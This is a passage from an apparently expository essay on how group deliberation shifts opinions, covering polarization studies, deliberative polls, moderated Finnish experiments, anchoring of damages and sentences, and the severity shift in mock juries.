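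Hiding participants from each other did not reliably stop them from becoming more extreme, a surprising result for a designer. Because they couldn't see each other's faces, they may have paid more attention to the group label they shared.

### The Colorado experiment

Much of the laboratory work used students and questions they had little reason to care about. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a study closer to real politics. They recruited 63 citizens from Boulder, Colorado, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They formed ten groups of about six people, screening participants so that the Boulder groups were liberal and the Colorado Springs groups were conservative.

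Each group had 15 minutes per issue to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and was told to try to reach a consensus. Participants recorded their own opinions anonymously on a ten-point scale before and after the discussions.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) report on ten groups that each discussed three issues. In 26 of the 30 discussions, members' views moved further in the direction their group already leaned. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative.

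| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two cities, in points | 4.59 | 6.24 |
| Median standard deviation within groups, in points | 1.17 | 0.69 |

The gap between the cities grew by 1.65 points, or 36 per cent. On average, each city moved about 0.8 points away from the other, or roughly +0.09 on the 0 to 1 polarization scale. Views within groups also became much more alike. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that both changes appeared in anonymous answers, so participants were not just being polite in front of their group.

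Other explanations for the shift are less plausible. The day's news would not easily push liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. Random variation in answers would tend to bring extreme views back towards the middle, but these views became more extreme. Chance is also an unlikely cause. If each discussion had been equally likely to shift views in either direction, 26 or more out of 30 would shift in the direction the group already leaned only about once in 30,000 tries. That figure overstates the certainty because the same ten groups held all the discussions, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

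The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a short, unguided conversation among politically like-minded people can make them more extreme, but much weaker evidence about deliberation in general. Participants had no balanced briefing, so they had to rely on the arguments they brought with them. No trained moderator asked for opposing arguments or drew out quiet doubters. Without mixed groups for comparison, we can't tell how much of the shift came from putting like-minded people together and how much came from 15 minutes of hurried talk with any six people.

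The instruction to seek consensus may account for much of the fall in the spread of views. It does not by itself explain why groups agreed on something more extreme than their starting average, but it could contribute if the most extreme members were also the most confident and the least willing to give way. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) suggests that reaching agreement matters. In groups that reached consensus, the initial average determined which way attitudes moved, while in groups that kept disagreeing, the direction depended on how spread out their views had been.

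The scale was another limitation, because the liberal groups started so near the top on global warming and civil unions that they had little room to move. The results may therefore understate how much they polarized, and the gap on those two issues probably widened mostly because the conservative groups moved. A ceiling also reduces the spread of answers, since people whose views differ beyond the top of the scale all have to choose the top answer.

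Nobody can be certain that the participants drifted without knowing what they would think after full consideration, but fifteen minutes of discussion with people who already agreed seems unlikely to lead them to a considered view.

### Sunstein's law and its conditions

Six years before the Colorado experiment, Sunstein gave the general pattern its best-known name, the "law of group polarization". It holds that deliberation tends to move groups, and the individuals in them, towards a more extreme point in the direction of their own earlier judgments. Sunstein (2009) put it more bluntly in *Going to Extremes*, writing that "Groups go to extremes", though he added "usually" in the next sentence.

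His original article makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. He called his findings "statistical regularities, no more", and described polarization as the general rule where people lean one way but do not hold their views firmly. People who have thought about a question at length are the least likely to shift. Groups split evenly between two opposed camps tend to move towards the middle if their members are at all flexible. On factual questions, groups usually move towards the right answer when someone present knows it. A group may also stay where it is, or even move against its initial leaning, if the majority argues badly or a few dissenters argue well.

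That last condition makes the law hard to refute, because when a group fails to polarize, a defender can always say afterwards that its dissenters must have been persuasive. The other conditions are more useful to a designer, who can check before the first meeting whether people's views are settled, whether the camps are balanced and whether members share a strong identity. A group's initial lean does not always predict the direction in which it will move. For example, juries that start with low awards of punitive damages tend to raise them, which Sunstein attributes to higher sums being easier to argue for.

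He also identified conditions that make polarization worse: a shared identity, friendly feelings among members, the presence of a rival group, and the departure of people who dislike where the group is heading. When they leave, the group's average can become more extreme even if nobody changes their mind, so anyone measuring drift over a long process needs to follow those who leave as well as those who stay.

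Repeated meetings could matter most. Sunstein reasoned that if one discussion makes a like-minded group more extreme, a series of them should eventually make it more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. He presented this as a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tested it. He also found no adequate explanation in the literature for why groups stop polarizing, though he guessed that it often takes an outside shock, such as new members with new arguments.

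All these claims concern groups whose members supply the arguments themselves. Sunstein acknowledged in the same article that Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the briefing material the organisers supply.

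## Mixing the groups and balancing the information

Sunstein credited the briefing material, but deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several other ways. Their organisers mix people with different views, employ trained moderators and don't ask participants to agree on a conclusion. The results are good evidence that discussion need not make groups more extreme, but much weaker evidence about which of these features prevents it. To find that out, researchers have had to run experiments that change one or two features at a time.

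### Twenty-one deliberative polls

The political scientists who defined homogenization, polarization and domination measured them in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Eleven of the polls were in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. The groups discussed 139 issues in total, from health care to foreign policy, and the researchers scored each group on each issue it discussed, which made 2,601 group-issue pairs.

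The average polarization score was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle. The group moved towards its nearer extreme in 45.4 per cent of the pairs. Homogenization averaged 0.013 and was positive in 59.5 per cent of the pairs, so views became a little more alike. Domination averaged between −0.015 and 0.008, depending on whether the advantaged group was men, the better educated, people with higher incomes or those with all three advantages. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on each of the three dimensions.

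These numbers are tiny. A group of twenty that starts at 0.6 gets a polarization score of −0.025 if just five members each come down by 0.1. The like-minded groups in Colorado scored roughly +0.09, and the spread of their views fell about four times as much as in the polls.

The polarization scores were close to zero even though individual answers moved by 0.203 on average, or about two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement was surely noise, since the analysts compared participants only with their own earlier answers, and the control groups in the Meta polls showed how much answers change without discussion. Noise also pushes the polarization score slightly below zero, because a group that starts just above the midpoint by chance will tend to move back toward it. It is therefore safer to conclude that the groups did not polarize on average than that deliberation moderated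 them.

The analysts offer three explanations for why deliberative polls differ from other kinds of discussion. One is that participants make no collective decision. When a group has to agree, its members have a reason to go along with whichever option seems to be winning, and they may stop examining the arguments once they see which option that is.

They also point out that moderators discourage participants from announcing their overall position during the discussion. A participant may argue that a carbon tax would raise heating bills, which would be unfair to poor households, but nobody calls for a show of hands on the tax. Participants then know less about where the others stand, which should weaken social comparison.

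The remaining explanation is that organizers randomly sample participants and then randomly assign them to groups. Each group should then contain roughly the range of views in the whole population, and its members should bring a similarly wide range of arguments.

All three explanations are plausible, but the data cannot separate them because every poll had all three features. The polls also shared balanced briefings, moderators and panels of experts, any one of which could account for most of the effect. The analysts call for experiments that vary the features. The answer matters in practice because some of the features are hard to copy. A citizens' assembly has to vote on its recommendations, so its organisers need to know whether mixed groups and good moderation are enough when members cannot leave a question open.

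### America in One Room

The near-zero scores describe whole groups and don't show whether people from opposed political camps come closer together. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied this at America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. The survey organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters, of whom 523 completed the event, and a control group of 844 who only answered the surveys. Participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend and discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

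Participants rated 47 policy proposals before and after deliberating, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats gave the most extreme answer on one side and at least 15 per cent of Republicans gave the most extreme answer on the other. In each party, most of those who took a side also took the same side as their party's most extreme respondents.

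The researchers report that the parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though their published averages imply 23. They count 19 of the changes as statistically significant, including one on rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. Compared with changes in the control group, 20 were significant. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals.

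The table shows five of the 26. Its last column is the average for an imaginary group of half Democrats and half Republicans.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties | Average of an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 | 5.18 → 3.56 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 | 6.69 → 7.68 |
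| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 | 5.79 → 4.46 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 | 4.75 → 2.43 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 | 5.80 → 5.45 |

A smaller gap between the parties means less partisan polarization, but group polarization can still occur, and on some proposals it did. On protection for people brought to the country as children, the parties came almost a point closer, but the evenly split group moved from 6.69 to 7.68, a polarization score of about +0.10. That is as large as the shift in Colorado. On bonds for newborns, the score would be +0.23, because both parties turned against the idea and Democrats moved further.

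The published averages imply that an evenly split group would have moved towards its nearer extreme on 17 of the 26 proposals, with an average score of about +0.02 across all 26. This calculation is rough, since the real groups included independents and were rarely split evenly. But it shows that a designer who wants to bring opposed camps together and avoid group polarization has to measure the two separately.

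Both parties moved toward the other's position, though usually on different subjects. Republicans moved most on immigration, while Democrats moved most on several expensive economic proposals after discussing the national debt and regional differences in the cost of living. Fishkin and colleagues had predicted convergence. Their reasoning applied persuasive arguments theory in reverse: they thought partisans had formed their views on one-sided arguments and had seldom considered the other side's case, so hearing it would bring them closer together.

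People who started at 0 or 10 also moved inwards. For example, Republicans who most strongly wanted fewer refugees went from 10 to 6.49. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, so some of this would have happened anyway. But on all 26 proposals, the strongest supporters and opponents converged significantly more than those in the control group.

Feelings about the other party also improved. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher ratings are warmer, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group hardly changed. Hostility towards a rival group makes group polarization worse, so warmer feelings might have helped people listen. However, the surveys cannot show which change came first.

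### Random seats at a town meeting

America in One Room compared people who attended an event with people who did not, while "Our Budget, Our Economy" allowed researchers to compare attendees who sat with different people. The organisation AmericaSpeaks held this public meeting in 19 American cities on 26 June 2010, with nearly 3,000 participants. Seated at tables of about ten, each with a moderator, they spent the day reading balanced material and discussing how to reduce the federal deficit.

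The organisers assigned seats at random, so some tables leaned left and others right by chance. Before and after the discussions, researchers surveyed participants on six proposals, such as taxing the rich or cutting social security and Medicare, and used the answers to place them on a left-right scale. The analysis covered 2,793 people at 339 tables.

People's views moved toward those of their tablemates. Someone at a conservative table became more conservative than a similar person at a liberal table, and the effect was large. The researchers found no sign of group polarization, which they defined as an extra shift among people surrounded by their own side. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all responded to the table's views to about the same degree. The same pattern appeared at a 2007 meeting on health care in California.

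The researchers conclude that their results are inconsistent with Sunstein's law, but they tested a demanding version of it. A conservative at a conservative table still ended up further right than the same person would have at a mixed one. That finding is more important for anyone worried about drift. It comes close to the thought experiment of rerunning a deliberation with only the seating plan changed, and the seating plan affected what people believed by the end of the day.

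Whether this was drift depends on why participants moved. The researchers doubt that participants were conforming, because they completed the final survey privately. But the Colorado participants also answered anonymously, and their answers still shifted. Privacy removes the motive to be polite, but people may still compare themselves with others or defer to them. Stronger evidence of persuasion is that participants who found the discussion informative tended to move against their own side. Among them, liberals became more willing to cut programmes and conservatives more willing to tax the rich. However, participants rated the discussion themselves, and they may have called it informative because it changed their minds.

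Random assignment also leaves more variation between groups than organisers might expect. With random groups of ten, the standard deviation of the group averages is about a third of the standard deviation of individual opinions. Groups of forty would halve the variation but leave less time for each person to speak. If organisers know people's opinions in advance, they can do better by giving every table the same mix, or by moving people between tables during the event.

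### Like-minded groups with rules and a facilitator

The eighty papers that Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed in 2023 split about evenly on whether deliberation polarizes. We can learn little more by counting papers, because the studies differ in who took part, what they read and how the researchers measured the result. Experiments that hold most of these things constant are more useful.

Finnish political scientists ran an experiment on immigration in Turku in 2012. They surveyed a random sample of residents and scored attitudes from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most supportive), leaving out people near the middle. They then randomly assigned volunteers from each camp to a mixed group, a like-minded group or a control group that only completed surveys. Each mixed group had four opponents and four supporters of immigration. In total, 207 people took part in 11 mixed groups, 10 like-minded groups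 of supporters and five of opponents.

Everyone who attended was treated the same except for the composition of their group. They saw a short briefing of basic facts and were asked to justify their opinions and respect other people's. A trained moderator then led about four hours of discussion, including a lunch break. Nobody told them whether their group was mixed or like-minded.

The control group was essential because its members moved towards the middle without discussing anything. Immigration opponents' scores rose by 0.49 points and supporters' scores fell by 0.51. The last column of the table below subtracts these changes.

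| Initial view of immigration | Type of group | Change on the 14-point scale | Change compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Mixed | +1.79 | +1.30 |
| Opposed | Like-minded | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| Supportive | Mixed | About 0 | About +0.5 |
| Supportive | Like-minded | Small rise | More than +0.5 |

Unlike in Colorado, opponents who talked only to other opponents did not become more opposed. The researchers conclude that deliberative rules can prevent the harm that like-minded discussion might otherwise do. That is a fair reading of the results for opponents, but supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more extreme, and their shift looks larger when compared with controls than it does in the raw figures.

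Compared with the controls, all four sets of participants moved in favour of immigration. A shared influence could explain this. The arguments for tolerance may have been better, or people discussing immigration under supervision at a university may have felt that tolerant answers were expected. The researchers reply that the surveys were anonymous and that opponents in like-minded groups had become even more favourable three weeks later, rising from 5.05 at the start to 6.15. This makes a passing wish to please less likely, but it cannot show that participants would accept the change on full consideration.

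The facts in the briefing did not explain the shift either. The share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43 to 63 per cent, with similar gains in every type of group. But opponents who learned more did not change their opinions more, and among supporters in like-minded groups, only those who learned little became more extreme. Fishkin and colleagues note that when organisers of deliberative polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Balanced information may still matter as material for discussion, but handing it out is unlikely to be enough on its own.

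Every group in Turku had a moderator and rules, so the experiment could not show what would have happened without them. A later Finnish experiment, reported in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), provided that comparison. The researchers formed like-minded groups of people with positive or negative attitudes to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned people to free discussion or to discussion under deliberative norms. Some groups met in person and others online. The groups that talked freely polarized, and those with deliberative norms did not.

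*Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) gives more detail on part of the same project, in which 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of Swedish in Finland. A citizens' petition to end compulsory Swedish lessons had made the subject prominent at the time. Half of the groups had discussion rules and a moderator, and the other half had neither. The rules asked people to listen, to give reasons that others could examine and to stay open to other views. The moderator enforced the rules and otherwise intervened mainly when the discussion stalled or lost focus.

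According to the researchers, people who agree have little reason to look for weaknesses in their own case. A moderator can remind them that people outside the room think differently and may have good reasons. This would work against a one-sided pool of arguments even though nobody from the other side is present.

The Finnish experiments suggest that rules and a moderator can stop like-minded groups from becoming more extreme, and that mixing people with different views has a further effect. In Turku, opponents of immigration moved almost three times as far in mixed groups as in like-minded ones, and 14 of the 44 in mixed groups ended the day on the supportive side, compared with 6 of the 42 in like-minded groups. It is unclear whether the rules or the moderator matter more, because Lindell and colleagues tested the two together.

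Neither experiment included mixed groups without a moderator or rules. The nearest evidence is from *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, in which undergraduates were put in evenly split groups and the opposing camps moved closer together. However, those students had no particular stake in most of the questions, and people in a bitter political dispute might need more help.

Some like-minded groups may also moderate for other reasons. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had like-minded and mixed groups decide how to divide money. They expected polarization but found that deliberation moderated preferences. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes a similar preregistered experiment, in which 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Such choices differ from opinions about public policy because participants can see that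 every extra euro for the charity leaves less for them. The result is still a reason not to assume that a like-minded group will polarize whenever nobody intervenes.

Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that the Turku participants who polarized did not differ from those who moderated in their socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles. Organisers therefore have little reason to expect that they can identify in advance the people most likely to become extreme and seat them carefully. Who else was in the room seems to have mattered more. In a review of research on citizens' assemblies, *Internal dynamics at work*, Lindell (2023) reports that the low number of immigrants present was an important factor behind the shifts that did occur against immigration. A group can therefore have balanced opinions and still lack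 the people whom the decision would affect most.

She also warns against treating every move towards an extreme as a failure, because some participants may have worked out what they really want. A facilitator who always presses a group to doubt itself could prevent justified change as well as drift.

### Attendance, evaluation and the choice of briefing

People who attend a deliberation may be unusually willing to listen. If the most committed partisans stay at home, a calm discussion among the rest is a poor guide to what would happen with everyone present. In Turku, among people who received a final invitation, about 66 per cent of immigration supporters attended but only 47 per cent of opponents did, and the opponents who came were more moderate than those who stayed away.

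Random assignment addresses part of this objection. Both types of group drew on the same pool of volunteers, so selective attendance should not by itself explain why opponents moved further in mixed groups. The more extreme opponents who did attend also moved further than the moderate ones. Even in like-minded groups they became more favourable to immigration by over 1.2 points, though some of that would be the usual tendency of extreme answers to move back towards the middle. Random assignment cannot show how the absentees would have behaved. Payments, help with travel and persistent recruitment can reduce the problem, but organisers who claim that a process represents everyone should also find out what the people who declined think, and why they declined.

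A related worry is that many of the evaluators believe in the method. Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, and he and Alice Siu run the centre at Stanford University that promotes it. Evaluators make many small decisions that can favour a result. In America in One Room, for example, the researchers counted the parties as depolarized if they ended up on the same side of a question, even if the distance between them had grown. They also focused on the 26 proposals with the largest partisan divisions, where the parties had the most room to converge.

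These choices do not undermine the main finding. The researchers stated their criteria, published the averages for each proposal and compared the changes with a control group, so readers can check how much the results depend on the definitions. Only one of the 19 significant results relied on the rule about ending up on the same side. Researchers studying other formats, in Finland and at the AmericaSpeaks meetings, also found little polarization. But most of these researchers are sympathetic to deliberation. A study designed jointly with sceptics, who agreed beforehand on what would count as failure, would be more convincing than another favourable result from sympathetic researchers.

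The hardest objection concerns the briefing, because the people who write it can influence every group at once. To keep the briefing neutral, the organisers in Turku left out politically controversial material, including statistics on crime and unemployment, but critics of immigration often rely on those subjects. Participants still raised them, though without the organisers' figures to support or correct what they said. Balancing the briefing also requires someone to decide which positions to include. America in One Room drew its proposals largely from presidential candidates and other policy makers, so it left out ideas that none of them had taken up.

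Organisers usually respond to concerns about slanted material by sharing control over it. At America in One Room, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee vetted the briefing, and neutral fact-checkers answered questions during the event. Opinions moved towards the Democrats on some subjects and towards the Republicans on others, which is evidence against a general slant, but not against a slant on immigration alone. Experts who appear in person may also influence participants through their charisma and speaking skill as well as their evidence, and Lindell notes that researchers have studied this surprisingly little. She cites a proposal to hold small-group discussions before and after each hearing, so that participants neither defer blindly to experts nor pick out only what suits them.

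Vetting shows that a briefing is acceptable to the committee, whose members may share assumptions that none of them notices. To test for this directly, researchers could have two teams with opposing sympathies each write a briefing they consider fair, then randomly assign the two versions to groups. If groups given different versions reached clearly different conclusions, the choice of author would have influenced the outcome.

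## Anchors, frames and scales at the start of a discussion

A briefing can be fair to both sides and still influence every group through how it words the question. A question about how much a city should spend on parks may mention last year's budget. A description of a housing policy has to say either that 90 per cent of tenants will keep their homes or that 10 per cent will lose them. Participants also need a unit for their answers, such as pounds or points on a scale. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how much such details matter, often by asking people to award money or choose a prison sentence.

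### How a first number influences judgment

Anchoring is the pull of an initial number or proposal, even an uninformative one, on later judgments. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that always stopped at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65.

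Later researchers have readily reproduced the effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, note that a large replication project found effects two to three times larger than the original ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers of people shown high and low anchors differ by that much, the typical person who saw the high number gives a higher answer than about four fifths of those who saw the low one.

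The anchoring effect was smaller or absent, however, when the number was random, when people had an incentive to answer well, or when researchers tried to correct the bias. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and noted that the effects were weaker and less consistent in the later studies than in the early ones.

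If random numbers influence people less than other anchors do, people are probably treating many anchors as information. That can be sensible, since last year's budget is evidence of what parks cost. An observer therefore cannot assume that people are drifting whenever they respond to an anchor or defer to a knowledgeable neighbour.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust their answer, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for this one-directional adjustment, and Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, describe two explanations that researchers now prefer. The first is selective accessibility, in which people consider whether the anchor might be right and search their memory for facts that fit it. Those facts are still on their minds when they choose their own answer.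 A juror who wonders whether an injury is worth $5 million may think first of the plaintiff's sleepless nights and lost career.

The second explanation, scale distortion, is that the anchor changes how people use the scale but not their beliefs. After the juror hears $5 million, $400,000 sounds modest, though the injury seems no worse than before. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither explanation and that each may account for some cases.

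If an anchor brings one-sided facts to mind, discussion with people who remember other facts could help. If it only distorts how people use the scale, better arguments won't help much, but a different scale might.

### Damages requests and the defence's reply

Courts supply a natural test, because a plaintiff's lawyer often names a sum and the jury then has to choose one. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996) gave undergraduates a simulated civil case, based on a real one, and varied only how much the injured woman asked for. *Why do people always sue for ludicrous amounts of money?* (2012), a blog post that quotes a book on pricing, gives the rounded results:

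| Amount requested | Average award |
|---|---|
| $100 | $990 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

Raising the request from $100 to $20,000 multiplied the award by about 36. Another 200-fold increase, from $5 million to $1 billion, raised the award by only 11 per cent. An anchor's influence therefore weakens as it becomes absurd, but here the larger request still did not lower the award.

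Bornstein had expected the billion-dollar request to put people off. In *What determines how juries decide?*, he said that participants thought a woman who asked for more was more selfish, and did not think she had suffered more. They still gave her more money and were more likely to find in her favour. This result fits scale distortion well and is hard to explain as a sensible response to information about the injury.

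Other researchers have found that excessive requests backfire. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* describes an experiment in which Marti and Wissler had mock jurors consider requests of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million for pain and suffering. The middle request produced the highest awards, apparently because people saw the largest as overreaching. Bystranowski and colleagues report that findings are mixed, and that even extreme requests raised awards in some experiments.

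Their own meta-analysis covers 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. An anchor moved judgments by an average of 0.58 standard deviations compared with no anchor, though they found some signs of publication bias, which would mean the true effect is smaller. Legal training does not fully prevent the effect. In experiments by Birte Englich and colleagues, participants, including professional judges, gave longer sentences when the prosecutor demanded more, even when they knew the demand was random.

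Defence lawyers can propose a lower damages figure than the plaintiff's, but many worry that jurors will take it as an admission of fault. A randomized experiment used a shortened medical malpractice trial to test the effect of different defence replies. The plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for non-economic harm such as pain. The defence either suggested $50,000 if the jurors awarded anything, ignored the request, or attacked it as outrageous. Suggesting $50,000 did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable. But none of the three replies did much to counter the $5 million request, and the choice of reply made some difference only when the plaintiff had asked for $250,000. The $5 million request slightly reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning, but the larger awards far outweighed that reduction.

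An opposing number worked better in a criminal case. Imhoff and Nickolaus asked 475 German law students to sentence a man who had killed his partner's lover with a bottle. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. Both demands influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference. The results best fitted the idea that some students followed one demand and some the other, rather than each averaging the two. A jury or assembly in that position would begin with a wider spread of views, which might give it more to discuss.

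The effect is harder to isolate in real trials, since lawyers presumably ask for more when the injuries are worse. Bystranowski and colleagues nonetheless consider the observational studies consistent with the experiments.

### Whether groups correct an anchor

Most of these experiments recorded individual decisions, so discussion might still undo these effects, but early research gave little reason to expect that. Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, found that groups were no better than individuals at resisting anchors. One explanation is that members' opening estimates also act as anchors, and the group settles somewhere among them. That helps if the members formed their estimates independently, but not if the same outside number had already influenced them all.

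Suppose three people would estimate 40, 50 and 60 on their own, but a number in the briefing lowers each estimate by 15, so they start the discussion at 25, 35 and 45. If they compromise on the average, their individual differences cancel out but the full shared error remains, and they answer 35 instead of 50.

Later experiments mostly support this picture. *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts on use of the anchoring* reports that groups responded to anchors much as individuals did, although discussion let people move somewhat further from the anchor than they had on their own. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* compared individuals with groups of three on a problem about how much stock to order before demand is known. The groups relied on anchors as much as the individuals did but made fewer errors.

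Meub and Proeger (2017), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, found that groups reduced anchoring bias on factual questions, though they did not eliminate it. When groups estimated probabilities or put a price on something, they were as biased as individuals. On a factual question, a member who knows the answer can often convince the others. Nobody can settle what something is worth in the same way, so a group is less able to correct itself. This is discouraging for reflection on values, although a price in an experiment is very different from a considered moral view.

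In three studies reported in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018) found that anchors biased the decisions of cooperative groups. They found evidence that the anchor influenced each member's preference early on, but not that it led the group to share mainly the information that fitted it. The bias was weaker when members had to account for how they reached their decision, and when they were competing with one another. Perhaps people are less likely to accept an anchor when they have a reason to scrutinise their own or each other's estimates.

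Speakers can also anchor one another. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) built a mathematical model of a group whose members reason well within ordinary human limits, and found that the consensus depended on the order in which they spoke. Speaking order can therefore matter even when members are not foolish or timid, though a model cannot show how strong the effect is in a real meeting.

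### The severity shift

Groups can also raise a number when nobody outside the group has suggested one. The main evidence is an experiment on punitive damages, sums meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, recruited 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 mock juries of about six. Each juror recorded a private judgment before the jury deliberated.

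The researchers expected problems with dollar awards because of an earlier study, in which they had asked 899 people in Austin, Texas, to judge 28 personal injury cases. Some people rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was or how much punishment it deserved, on scales from 0 to 6, and others chose a sum in dollars. People broadly agreed in their ratings, and the researchers calculated that groups of men, women, rich people and poor people would rank the cases in much the same way. But the sums varied so much that the median award from one group of twelve people was a very poor guide to the median from another.

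The researchers compared jurors setting dollar awards to people in experiments who assign numbers to the loudness of tones without a reference tone. Those people agree about which tones are louder, but one might rate a very loud tone 50 and another might rate it 5,000. Similarly, jurors agreed that a company had behaved badly but had no common rule for converting that judgment into dollars.

The Phoenix study tested whether deliberation would make jury awards less erratic and found that it made them more erratic. Juries' awards were also systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier private awards, which the researchers call the severity shift. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, an earlier analysis of the same juries by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, reported that 21 per cent of verdicts were at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

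On the bounded punishment scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary group polarization. When groups used money instead of a rating, the same kind of discussion mostly pushed the amounts upwards.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for higher punitive damages are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. Someone who wants a larger award can easily say that a large company will hardly notice $200,000, while someone who wants a smaller one has to plead for leniency towards a defendant whom everyone has just agreed to punish.

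This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after they had the data, and they had first offered another. Their earlier analysis reported that deliberation raised large awards and lowered small ones, and attributed this to the dollar scale, which has a floor at zero and no ceiling. The published article presents the upward shift as general and relies on the asymmetry to explain it.

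Averaging could also account for part of the shift. If six jurors privately favour $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $2 million, their median is $150,000, but their average is $475,000. A jury that simply averaged these figures would award more than three times its median, even if no one made a persuasive argument. But averaging cannot explain verdicts above the highest individual figure, so something in the discussion must have contributed to those.

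The shift may also have been an improvement rather than drift. Schkade and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule this out without an independent theory of the right award. If the arguments for higher awards were good, the jurors might have accepted them after full consideration. But an argument can be easier to voice than its opposite without being better. The same imbalance could affect a discussion of values, since people may find it easier to defend generosity in public than restraint. This could explain why all four sets of participants in the Turku experiment moved in favour of immigration.

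### Criticism of the jury experiments

In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, the legal scholar Neal Feigenson (2003) reviewed the researchers' book on this and related experiments. He accepted that their results were reliable and called the severity shift a striking contribution. But he objected that they portrayed juries as worse than the data justified, and that they said too little about the cases they gave participants and about how real juries award punitive damages.

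Real juries may be steadier than those in experiments. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found in 1997 that the compensation a jury awards is a fairly good predictor of the punitive damages it adds, at least on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as the same step. Schkade and colleagues replied that the awards still vary greatly in actual dollars. Their own experiments had held compensation constant, whereas a real jury that has just agreed on compensation has a reference point for the punishment, so different juries may choose more similar sums.

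Feigenson also questioned the researchers' standard for a good verdict. He thought they had judged awards mainly by whether they would deter harm efficiently and had neglected retribution. In another of the book's experiments, 58 per cent of mock juries awarded punitive damages in cases where the courts had ultimately refused them. The juries were not necessarily wrong, since juries may legitimately bring in values that judges overlook. Exxon paid for some of the research and had an obvious interest in its conclusions. Feigenson did not hold the funding against the research, and most of his objections concern interpretation.

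These criticisms weaken the case for taking punitive damages away from juries more than they weaken the evidence for the severity shift. Researchers measure the shift by comparing a jury's award with its members' own earlier figures, which does not require a standard for the correct award. Mock juries cannot establish how large the shift would be after a long trial with a real defendant.

### Frames and mixed discussion

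Even without a suggested number, the way a choice is described can affect people's answers, an effect researchers call framing. Some frames are logically equivalent, such as the two descriptions of the housing policy above. Others emphasize different considerations, as when one newspaper covers a demonstration as a matter of free speech and another covers it as a threat to public order.

The time unit used to state an amount can also act as a frame. In one mock injury case, 180 adults eligible for jury service chose an award for two years of pain. Some heard a request for a lump sum of $175,000, and others heard almost the same amount expressed as $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month. Awards were larger after the lump sum and the hourly rate than after the monthly rate or no request.

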